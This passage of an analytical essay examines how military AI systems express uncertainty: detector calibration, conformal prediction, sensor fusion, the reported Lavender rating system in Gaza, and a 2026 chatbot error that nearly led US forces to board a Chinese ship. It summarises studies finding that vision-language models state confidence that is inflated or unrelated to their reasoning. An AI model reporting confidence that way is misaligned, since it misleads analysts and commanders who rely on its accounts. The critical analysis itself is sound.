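| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.155, so confidence differs from accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. If Simpson's 90% was an average confidence score, the error in the Air Force test was at least 0.65, no matter how the detections were spread across the bands.

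A model with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. If 1% of the vehicles in an area were launchers, a model that gave every vehicle a 1% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone find them. The calibration error also describes only the test conditions. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a confidence band, so a detector that is too confident in snow and too cautious on bare ground may look well calibrated over a year.

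Lehmann and colleagues measured this error in 16 models on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. On clean pictures the models averaged 84% accuracy with an error of roughly 0.04. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and the error rose to 0.40 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15% and the error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model, a range that includes the 0.65 from the Air Force test. Noise did more damage than cloud, and blur did less. Almost every model was overconfident.

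A buyer also could not have picked the safest model from a test on clean pictures, because the ranking by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking at the middle level of cloud. These tests used artificial damage and mostly covered types of land and scenery, not vehicles, so the numbers don't transfer to a missile detector. The direction of the error probably does, since it appeared under all three kinds of damage.

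Few developers in this field seem to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose satellite-image models and found no calibration measure in any of them. For radar, the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists calibration as future work. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on drones that detect people in infrared, notes that developers of recent detectors for such tiny targets focused on accuracy and did not evaluate the confidence scores.

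### Corrections that depend on familiar pictures

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the half-hidden vehicle's scores become 2.5, 1.35 and 0.95, and "launcher" drops from 87% to 65%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this method, which takes little computation, works well on familiar data, and it has been the standard remedy since.

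It works badly when conditions change, because T was fitted to the old ones. Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on 400 clean pictures per dataset, then applied it under the middle level of cloud. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error rose from 0.400 to 0.403. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that in driving scenes, too, corrections fitted after training lost most of their benefit on corrupted inputs. Corrections held up better when they also took account of how familiar the input was. A unit could refit T in each new theatre, but it would need pictures from that theatre for which it knows the right answers.

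An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose percentages the developer averages, so disagreement between them lowers the result. If three of five models give "launcher" 90% and two give it 10%, the average is 58%. The method fails when all five make the same mistake, which is likely if they were all trained on the same oblique pictures. In the cloud tests, ensembles of five helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud but left large errors. For one model, they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Lehmann and colleagues varied only the final layer of each network. Five entirely separate networks might have given more usefully different results, but would have needed more computing.

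The researchers also tried a Gaussian process as the model's final layer, which averages over many possible boundaries between labels. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. This trade-off could be reasonable for a force that expects bad weather, if the force can tell when the weather is bad.

A unit might instead accept that confidence scores are imperfect and send the lowest-scoring detections to an analyst. Lehmann and colleagues tested this approach by discarding the least confident 10% of predictions. On clean images, the remaining predictions were more accurate, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage to the images increased, because many wrong predictions had high scores. In a case like Simpson's, an operator who checked only low-scoring detections would have missed most of the errors.

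### Warnings about unfamiliar pictures

Another approach is to test whether a picture resembles the training data before anyone relies on the label. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then tried six methods of telling which collection a single picture came from. Given one picture from each collection, the methods picked out the unfamiliar one 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to classify 95% of the pictures from one collection correctly, the methods misclassified at least 83% of those from the other.

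Tests on batches of 16 to 64 pictures worked better, and one was reliable even with 16. A batch test can show a drone unit that conditions have changed, but it can't identify which detection is wrong, and a commander worried about one vehicle may have only one picture of it.

A model can also classify unfamiliar images correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared four trained copies of one radar model on the same 1,345 images. The copies classified these images very well on average, but the outlier-detection method marked between 45% and 93% of them as outliers, depending on the copy. Many of the flagged images would therefore have been labeled correctly.

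Shaya suggests a check based on the angle of a radar image rather than its content. The angle is always known, so software could compare it with the angles in the training library and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is too large. Shaya did not test this rule, but it would take little effort, and a similar check on sensor and angle would have flagged the second set of data in the Air Force test. The rule cannot catch a change that nobody records, such as a new paint scheme or a camouflage net.

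### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. In a simple version with a 90% target, a developer takes 99 labelled pictures that the model has not trained on and notes the percentage it gave the correct label in each. The developer then finds the highest threshold that at least 90 of the 99 percentages reach. If that is 7%, the software outputs every label that scores at least 7% on a new picture. The half-hidden vehicle, with 87%, 9% and 4%, becomes "launcher or tanker truck", which keeps the alternative that a single label would have dropped. The guarantee holds even if the percentages are badly calibrated.

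The promise depends on exchangeability, which means, roughly, that the new picture could just as well have been one of the 99. A change of sensor or season breaks this condition, and so does a change in the mix of objects, even if each object looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage fell short of the target under both kinds of change. A threshold set on ordinary road traffic may therefore fail at a missile depot, where launchers are far more common.

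The 90% is also an average over all the pictures. If nine vehicles in ten are trucks, a system could meet the target by always including the right label for trucks and never for launchers. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure, where a system covers every familiar case but misses the unfamiliar ones. It proposes training a second model on recent labelled data to find where the first is likely to fail, but someone must again know the right answers to label that data.

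Several groups have tried to preserve the coverage guarantee when conditions change. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage on standard test images without new labels, but the sets grew larger. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), an earlier method requires precise knowledge of the kinds of change to expect and tends to produce large sets. For a vehicle in haze, a set such as "launcher, tanker truck, crane or bus" may accurately reflect the uncertainty. It gives the commander a reason to look again, but not enough information to make a decision.

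### Deception and conflicting sensors

An enemy makes all this harder by choosing what the sensors record. Conformal prediction applies to pictures that arrive as if at random, but an enemy puts a good decoy in the picture because the model mistakes it for a launcher. Recalibrating on captured decoys would help until the enemy built different ones. Defense One concludes from Simpson's test that false data could exploit the same weakness. Military developers have to expect such attacks. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, about work at the US Army's research laboratory, mentions infiltrated sensors that send bad data but gives no test results for the laboratory's remedy.

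A second sensor may expose the deception, provided that the fusion software preserves the disagreement. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, examined a method in which each sensor divides its belief among the labels and leaves the rest as uncertainty. The Dempster-Shafer rule then combines two sensors. The fused uncertainty is

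u = (u_1 × u_2) / (1 − C)

where u_1 and u_2 are the sensors' own uncertainties and C measures how much their beliefs conflict. Suppose a camera puts 0.8 on "launcher", a radar puts 0.8 on "tanker truck", and each leaves 0.2 as uncertainty. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the fused uncertainty is 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11. The two labels come out level at 0.44 each, which is reasonable. But the uncertainty is now lower than either sensor's own, although they flatly contradict each other. A developer who used that number as a warning light would have it go off just when an analyst most needed it.

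In tests on detecting drones with cameras, microphones and radio receivers, Golovchits and colleagues found that this rule did no better than averaging the sensors' probabilities. The type of output layer they used with it improved classification accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but on thermal video it produced more false boxes in frames with no drone.

### Models that answer questions about images

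Vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words, can be well calibrated on the kinds of questions they were trained to answer. In *EarthJev*, Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino (2026) trained several to answer questions about land cover in satellite images, such as whether a scene contains forest. On 36,028 new questions of the same kinds, the models were right 86–89.5% of the time, with a calibration error of only about 0.006. On other kinds of questions, including counting and relative position, most models were right about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 40% when choosing among four answers. Benfenati and colleagues did not report the calibration error for those questions and have not tested calibration in other regions or seasons.

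Other models give much worse confidence scores. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of Alibaba's Qwen answered 2,000 questions about ordinary photographs with an average confidence of 0.999 but was right only 55.6% of the time. The gap may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the score from short answers. Even so, a score that is nearly the same for every answer cannot help anyone choose which answers to check.

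Temperature scaling is often not available for commercial models because it needs internal scores that suppliers generally withhold (*Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, 2026). A user can still ask the model to state its confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found these statements poorly calibrated in many models, though noticeably better in models that use images in their reasoning. The stated confidence may also have little to do with the written reasoning, so an analyst who reads a sensible explanation followed by "9 out of 10" should not assume that the explanation produced the 9. When *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of one model's reasoning, the model's stated confidence in what the picture showed stayed almost the same in 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after training meant to improve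 calibration.

Overhead images pose a further difficulty for these models. *TDBench* (2025) simulated a drone camera at heights from 5 to 150 metres and found that the models generally detected objects less accurately as the camera climbed. Their accuracy on trucks and buses peaked at only 15 metres.

Image models are known to struggle with half-hidden objects, like the vehicle under the trees. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested eight models on scenes where something blocked the view or the perspective misled, and found that they were not cautious enough. Further training made them decline to answer more often, but mostly did not help them work out the scene. *HumblePRM* (2026) attributes this lack of caution to the usual training methods, which tend to reward a confident answer whether or not the image supports one. It instead scores what a model reports from the picture separately from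 the confidence the model then states. Models trained this way declined to answer questions about unclear pictures considerably more often and stayed about as accurate on clear ones.

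## Israel's Lavender scores and the time given to checking them

The detectors described so far label objects. According to six Israeli intelligence officers, software called Lavender gave each resident of Gaza a score estimating how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers spoke anonymously for *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of it. Wood and colleagues note that information about Lavender comes primarily from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts.

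The officers attributed the system's use to a change of policy. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could target any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for a few dozen senior commanders. For each man, an officer had to gather evidence of his role, find his house and establish when he was in it, which nobody could do by hand for tens of thousands of junior members. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked these junior members and did not know who they were.

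### From phone records to a rating

According to the officers, developers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model learned which characteristics they shared and searched for the same ones in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Almost everyone received a rating from 1 to 100. Three people familiar with the system gave the Washington Post a similar description, according to The Jerusalem Post. They said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his phone number or address, or appeared in Hamas files. Their account supports the officers', although some of the same people may have spoken to both newsrooms.

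A rating of 90 on such a scale need not mean a 90% chance. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who spoke to the German site netzpolitik.org in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. This method suits cases where developers have confirmed examples of only one kind. Here they had files on some militants, and everyone else was unlabelled, a group that mixed civilians with militants whom Israel had not identified. If the militants on file are typical of all militants, a model that learns to pick out the people on file will tend to produce

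output = (share of militants on file) × (chance that this person is a militant)

Suppose Israel had files on a quarter of the militants. Someone with an 80% chance of being a militant would get an output of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the developers would have to divide by 0.25 to recover the 80%. If the files covered half the militants, the same 0.20 would mean a 40% chance. The developers therefore need to know how many militants they have missed, which is close to what they built the system to find out. They also need the militants on file to be typical of all militants, and B.'s remark about junior members suggests that they weren't.

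A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data labelled as militants some people he did not regard as such, including employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on such data gives higher ratings to people whose calling patterns resemble those of rescue workers.

War also changes what the data mean. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), drawing on a Human Rights Watch analysis, notes that people in a devastated territory may change phones or move repeatedly because they have lost their homes. If the model learned from peacetime records, a displaced shopkeeper could look more like a militant in November than in September without having done anything suspicious. The Air Force's missile software had a similar problem when its sensor and viewing angle changed. How far this raised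 civilians' ratings in Gaza is unknown because the ratings have not been published.

### What a cut-off does to doubt

Someone has to choose the rating at which a person becomes a potential target. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav", who headed the data science and AI centre of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides.

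Once the unit has applied a cut-off of 80, the list includes both a man rated 81 and a man rated 99. An officer who receives the list without the ratings cannot tell which of them needs more checking. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of lowering the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong | Share wrong among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
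| 90 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 4% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 16% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 40% |
| 60 | 8,000 | 3,800 | 48% | 70% |

Each step doubles the list but multiplies the number of wrong names by about four or five. This is again because of the base rate. Far more people resemble a militant slightly than closely, and most of those with a slight resemblance are civilians. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 adds 2,400 militants and 3,600 civilians. Adding those civilians matters far more if the list is used to choose whom to bomb than if it is used to choose whom to investigate.

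B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. At its peak the system produced 37,000 names, but he said that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system began to list police officers and civil defence staff.

Rehak goes further, arguing that the targets never had a real basis in evidence because the military frequently adjusted the threshold to match the aircraft and ammunition available. The claim about the threshold is a fair reading of B.'s account, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The evidence that someone near the top of the ranking is a militant may be good however low the threshold is set. Lowering it adds names with weaker evidence behind them.

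In the same interview, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, cites an estimate of about 1,000 potential targets a day in Gaza and Lebanon. The figure comes from the arms maker Elbit Systems, which counted 850,000 real-time detections up to the end of 2025. It does not measure Lavender's output, and a count of detections may include the same vehicle many times.

### The 10% error rate

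About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. They judged that 90% had some affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for sweeping use. The sample was large enough for its purpose, since even with 300 names the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

It is harder to know which names the 90% covered, because it applied to those above whatever cut-off was in use when the staff drew the sample. In the invented table, a unit that measured a 10% error rate at a cut-off of 80 and then moved to 70 would still quote 10%, although a quarter of its list was wrong. Some reports multiply 10% by 37,000 to get 3,700 mistaken names, but that figure is right only if the error rate stayed the same while the list grew.

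The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. One officer asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or who had left it years before. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as affiliated, as the training data apparently did, they scored those workers as correct identifications. A case in Lebanon shows why the definition matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) describes how the Israeli military, which combines phone, camera and drone data to track Hezbollah, killed Ahmad Turmus, 62. His family said he was a former fighter who now did administrative work, and Israel said he handled military and financial matters. Both sides agree that he was connected to Hezbollah, so correctly rating his membership would not have resolved their disagreement over his role.

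The sample also did not test whether the army could find the right man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person's house. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they came home. If 90% of the names were right and, hypothetically, 90% of the phones were still with their owners, only 81% of the alerts would concern a member of Hamas. Even then, he might not be inside when the bomb fell, which the officers said sometimes happened.

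A higher error rate appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham. An interviewee who appears to have helped develop Lavender puts its margin of error at 15% and says that it linked 60,000–70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These numbers do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since a person can have two phones and the cut-off changed. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* faults the film for omitting independent verification and for subtitles that are more definite than the spoken Hebrew. In the subtitles, one speaker's "approval of, like, 500 for a single person" became "approval once to kill 500 for one human target". Abraham answered that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the film's makers had verified the identities and the cases, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director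 accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026). Abraham also reported the original Lavender story, so both error rates come from the same journalist, and no outsider has audited either.

### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. At first officers checked that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they only checked that the target had a man's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

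Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 460 people. A voice check can catch only targets of the wrong sex, so it removes a woman who is using a militant's old phone but not his brother. An officer who approved nearly every name may have shown automation bias or may have followed instructions. The sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence.

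A strike on a wrongly listed man could also kill many other people. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. Yet one officer who defended the practice said that it was worth taking time to verify a target only when he was a senior commander.

B. thought the system had proven itself, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testimony about how people chose targets gives his argument some weight. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises an October 2026 article in the newspaper Haaretz, in which a veteran said that reservists with no intelligence background sat in the Targeting Directorate and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Lavender may well have made fewer mistakes than these reservists, but the two can't be compared because the reservists' error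 rate is unknown.

The officers' accounts don't fully agree on timing. Several said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and one recalled that some weeks later the lists going into the tracking programs grew to include everyone it had marked. Another, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered dates. The disagreement leaves open how many people died because of a Lavender rating, and none of the officers could have counted those deaths.

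### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender is a database, not a system, intended to cross-reference intelligence sources and produce up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations. The IDF said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that it uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. According to the IDF, analysts must independently examine each case and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and IDF directives. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. The IDF also denied outright having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

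IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*. In statements quoted by The Times of Israel, the IDF said that Lavender generates no new intelligence and that its output, however accurate, is never the sole basis for choosing a target. In a longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) objects that the media reports rely on unidentified sources.

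The IDF answered *NAZA* on 1 October 2026. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports its response. The IDF said that AI has never independently selected targets, that only authorised intelligence officers identify them, and that its directives never gave automatic permission to endanger a fixed number of civilians. It also said that the interviewees had mostly seen the early, intelligence stages of a longer process and were guessing about the rest. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the IDF acknowledges that commanders worked with numerical thresholds for civilian harm, but says that these determined how senior the approving officer had to be.

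Much of the IDF's account can be true alongside the officers' testimony, because the IDF mainly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A database that is "not a list of confirmed operatives" can still supply a list of suspected ones. The objection about early stages is reasonable where the witnesses speak of final approvals, but it is weak on the 20-second checks, because the IDF itself says that checking a target's identity is the intelligence officers' job.

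Colonel Yoav described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that the IDF uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. The IDF might use the name "Lavender" only for the database and have another name for the software that rates people, or it might count only a final human decision as identification. It does not explain the discrepancy in the statements quoted here.

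### Records that could settle it

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But the organization conceded in its release *Gaza: Israeli Military’s Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far staff combined them with other intelligence.

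The most useful records would be the review logs, which would show each person's rating, that day's cut-off, how long the officer had the file open, which other sources he consulted and whether he rejected the name. If 10% of the names were wrong and officers could recognise half of those, they should have rejected about 5%. A rejection rate close to zero would support B.'s description of his role. A short review time would be weaker evidence on its own, since another analyst might already have spent an hour on the same person.

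An auditor would also need the original sample, the definition of affiliation that the checkers used, and a record of who died in each strike. The record of deaths may be unreliable. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, relays a +972 report that the army recorded everyone it killed on the algorithm's recommendation as a "terrorist". If so, the files would show almost no errors, however many there had been. The IDF says it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result.

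## The false report about a Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, US commanders appear to have acted on a chatbot's claim without knowing where it came from, whereas the officers who checked Lavender's names knew that a machine had supplied them. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that during the war with Iran, the military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the boarding off. The account relies on four unnamed people, and no official has confirmed it on the record.

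### From a manifest to a boarding party

US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had produced intelligence reporting about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about that reporting. Hindustan Times relays that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and gave the false answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

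| Step | What the next person received | What it probably did not show |
|---|---|---|
| The Hawaii command reports on the manifest | Information about the listed cargo | What was physically on board |
| The chatbot combines the sources | An answer naming nuclear components | How far each source supported the answer |
| The analyst formats the answer with AI | A normal-looking intelligence report | The analyst's question and the chatbot's first wording |
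| The report circulates | The same report, through official channels | Whether anyone had checked the claim |
| Commanders prepare a boarding | A task for crews and boarding teams | The evidence behind the task |

The right-hand column is inference from the sequence of events, since nobody has published the report or the exchange with the chatbot.

Accounts differ on how the intercepts reached the chatbot. The Indian Express writes that the analyst entered them, while most other outlets write that the chatbot drew on them itself. An analyst who entered the intercepts must have had them and could have checked the answer against them. If the chatbot found them itself, the analyst may never have opened them.

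CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a government tool or a commercial one. If the chatbot itself searched classified databases, it was presumably a government system, because public chatbots have no access to them. If the analyst instead pasted secret intercepts into a commercial product, that was also a security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, whose promoters said it could "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery". The analyst's two uses fit that description, but they would fit almost any chatbot. The Pentagon's contracts don't identify the tool either, because it had agreements with several suppliers,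 as Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes.

How the officials caught the error is also unclear. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, which other outlets do not repeat. Most accounts say only that officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. If they had to discover this, the report probably lacked a prominent label like the one the NGA puts on its machine-made products.

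### What a standard format tells its reader

The first use of AI produced the error, and the second made it look as if an analyst had checked it. If the analyst had forwarded a screenshot of the chat, readers would have seen that the answer came from a chatbot and could have doubted it. Instead, commanders received a document "formatted like any other" (The Maritime Executive, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*) and treated it as accurate. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a laundering of authority.

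The commanders had reason to trust the report. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on others to observe and interpret what they cannot. It gives the example of a military planner who cannot observe an enemy's missile systems first-hand. Similarly, an officer planning a boarding cannot look inside the ship's containers and has no time to reread the intercepts behind every report. A familiar format spares readers that work because they take it to mean that somebody has already done it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes analysts waiting hours or days for other agencies' comments, validation of sources or approval of a product. Whether the ship report went through any of these steps is unknown.

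The format was also some evidence of care, because an analyst who fills in a report by hand has to go back over the material at least once and may notice a gap. When software fills in the report, no one has to reread the material, so a finished look is weaker evidence that someone checked it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts have properly checked 95 of every 100 finished-looking reports, and that checked reports are right 90% of the time and unchecked ones 50%. About 88 of the 100 will be right. If easy formatting raises the number of unchecked reports from 5 to 40, only about 74 will be right. Readers used to the older reports will still expect 88, because the new ones look the same.

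Formatting may also have changed the wording. The chatbot might first have written that the goods "could be consistent with" a weapons programme, and the formatted report might then have stated this as fact. Or the chatbot's first answer might already have stated the false claim as fact, which is a common error for language models. A rule that formatting tools must preserve every qualification would have helped only in the first case.

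### One story and its many copies

News sites in at least five languages have carried the story, but they all rely on CNN, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence. Even NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), published in October, cites no other source for the episode.

Some details have more support than others. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four sources said that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. Outlets disagree on whether the most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from one source or two. The second phrase is an opinion about what China would have done. Perfil observes that too little information is public to judge it, and that neither the ship's name nor the exact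 date has come out.

Journalists also made the claims firmer as they rewrote them. CNN's sources spoke of components of a nuclear weapons programme, which TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* changed to "nuclear arms on board" in a headline. A summary line in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed the misidentification to the analyst instead of the chatbot. The Slovenian site 24ur's headline, *Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno*, credited CNN with the claim that AI had nearly caused a third world war. People dropped the qualifications while shortening the text for busy readers, quite possibly without using AI.

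Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. An unnamed Defense Department official said in a statement to The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". This neither confirms nor denies the story. Under that policy, the department would give the same response whether the story was true or false, so the lack of a denial is not evidence that it is true.

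### Claims about a wider problem

One of CNN's sources also described similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites veteran intelligence officials who said that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce and distribute work quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it. Another source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." No count of errors or second example supports these claims, and the concern about younger analysts may partly reflect the tendency of veterans in any profession to worry about younger colleagues' habits.

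The scale of use alone makes it easy to believe that other errors have happened, though. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If one in a thousand of 20 million prompts contributed a statement to an intelligence report, and 1% of those statements were wrong, there would be 200 false statements. Both rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Most such errors would never lead anyone to launch aircraft, so few would get the late, close look that exposed this one.

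Some outside research supports the worry about trust. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people spent less and less time checking the output of language models and relied on it even when they knew it was wrong. These findings concern users in general, not trained analysts working with classified material.

The sources also said that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. The Cipher Brief supports this independently of CNN. It lists how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis as an open question, and reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite it. The CIA has already produced what Ellis called its first fully autonomous intelligence report, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into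 all analysis platforms*. US agencies have had common rules for analysis since the 2000s, though, including rules on sourcing that might have exposed the error in the ship report if somebody had applied them.

### A faulty tool or faulty analysis

One could blame the chatbot. Its false answer was the whole basis of the operation, and there would have been no trouble if it had answered "the manifest does not show what these goods are for." On this view, the remedy is a better model or a ban on using current models for such questions.

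Others see the false report as a familiar kind of bad staff work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't brief the uncertainty behind their data or ask where the data came from. Two earlier mistakes, both made without chatbots, support her view. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none. The second was the flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, which partly prompted the common rules for analysis, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*.

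The second reading explains more of what happened. Chatbots give false answers every day, and those answers do not normally lead to military aircraft taking off. This one did only because an analyst passed it on and others started planning before anyone checked the evidence carefully. People did stop the operation, but very late. Chip.pl makes a similar point about human control: a person asked the question, and people circulated the report, prepared the operation and stopped it.

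The description "ordinary failure, only faster" is incomplete. Schneider also said that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and that the officer has much less visibility into where the data come from. An analyst who asks a chatbot to combine many sources may be unable to say which of them the claim rests on, whereas a careless officer in 1993 could at least name the report he had misread. The "faster" part is so far only an impression, because no one has said how long the analyst took or how long the work would have taken by hand.

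Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may well be, but TechRadar points out that nobody has said what checks the analyst or anyone else made before the report went out. If the analyst read the intercepts and made the same mistake as the chatbot, that would be poor judgement of a different kind. The log of the exchange would help to distinguish these cases. If the chatbot cited an intercept that contained nothing about nuclear parts, the analyst could have found the error by reading it for a minute. If the manifest listed something with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps, a careful person could have made the same mistake.

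### From documents to sensor data

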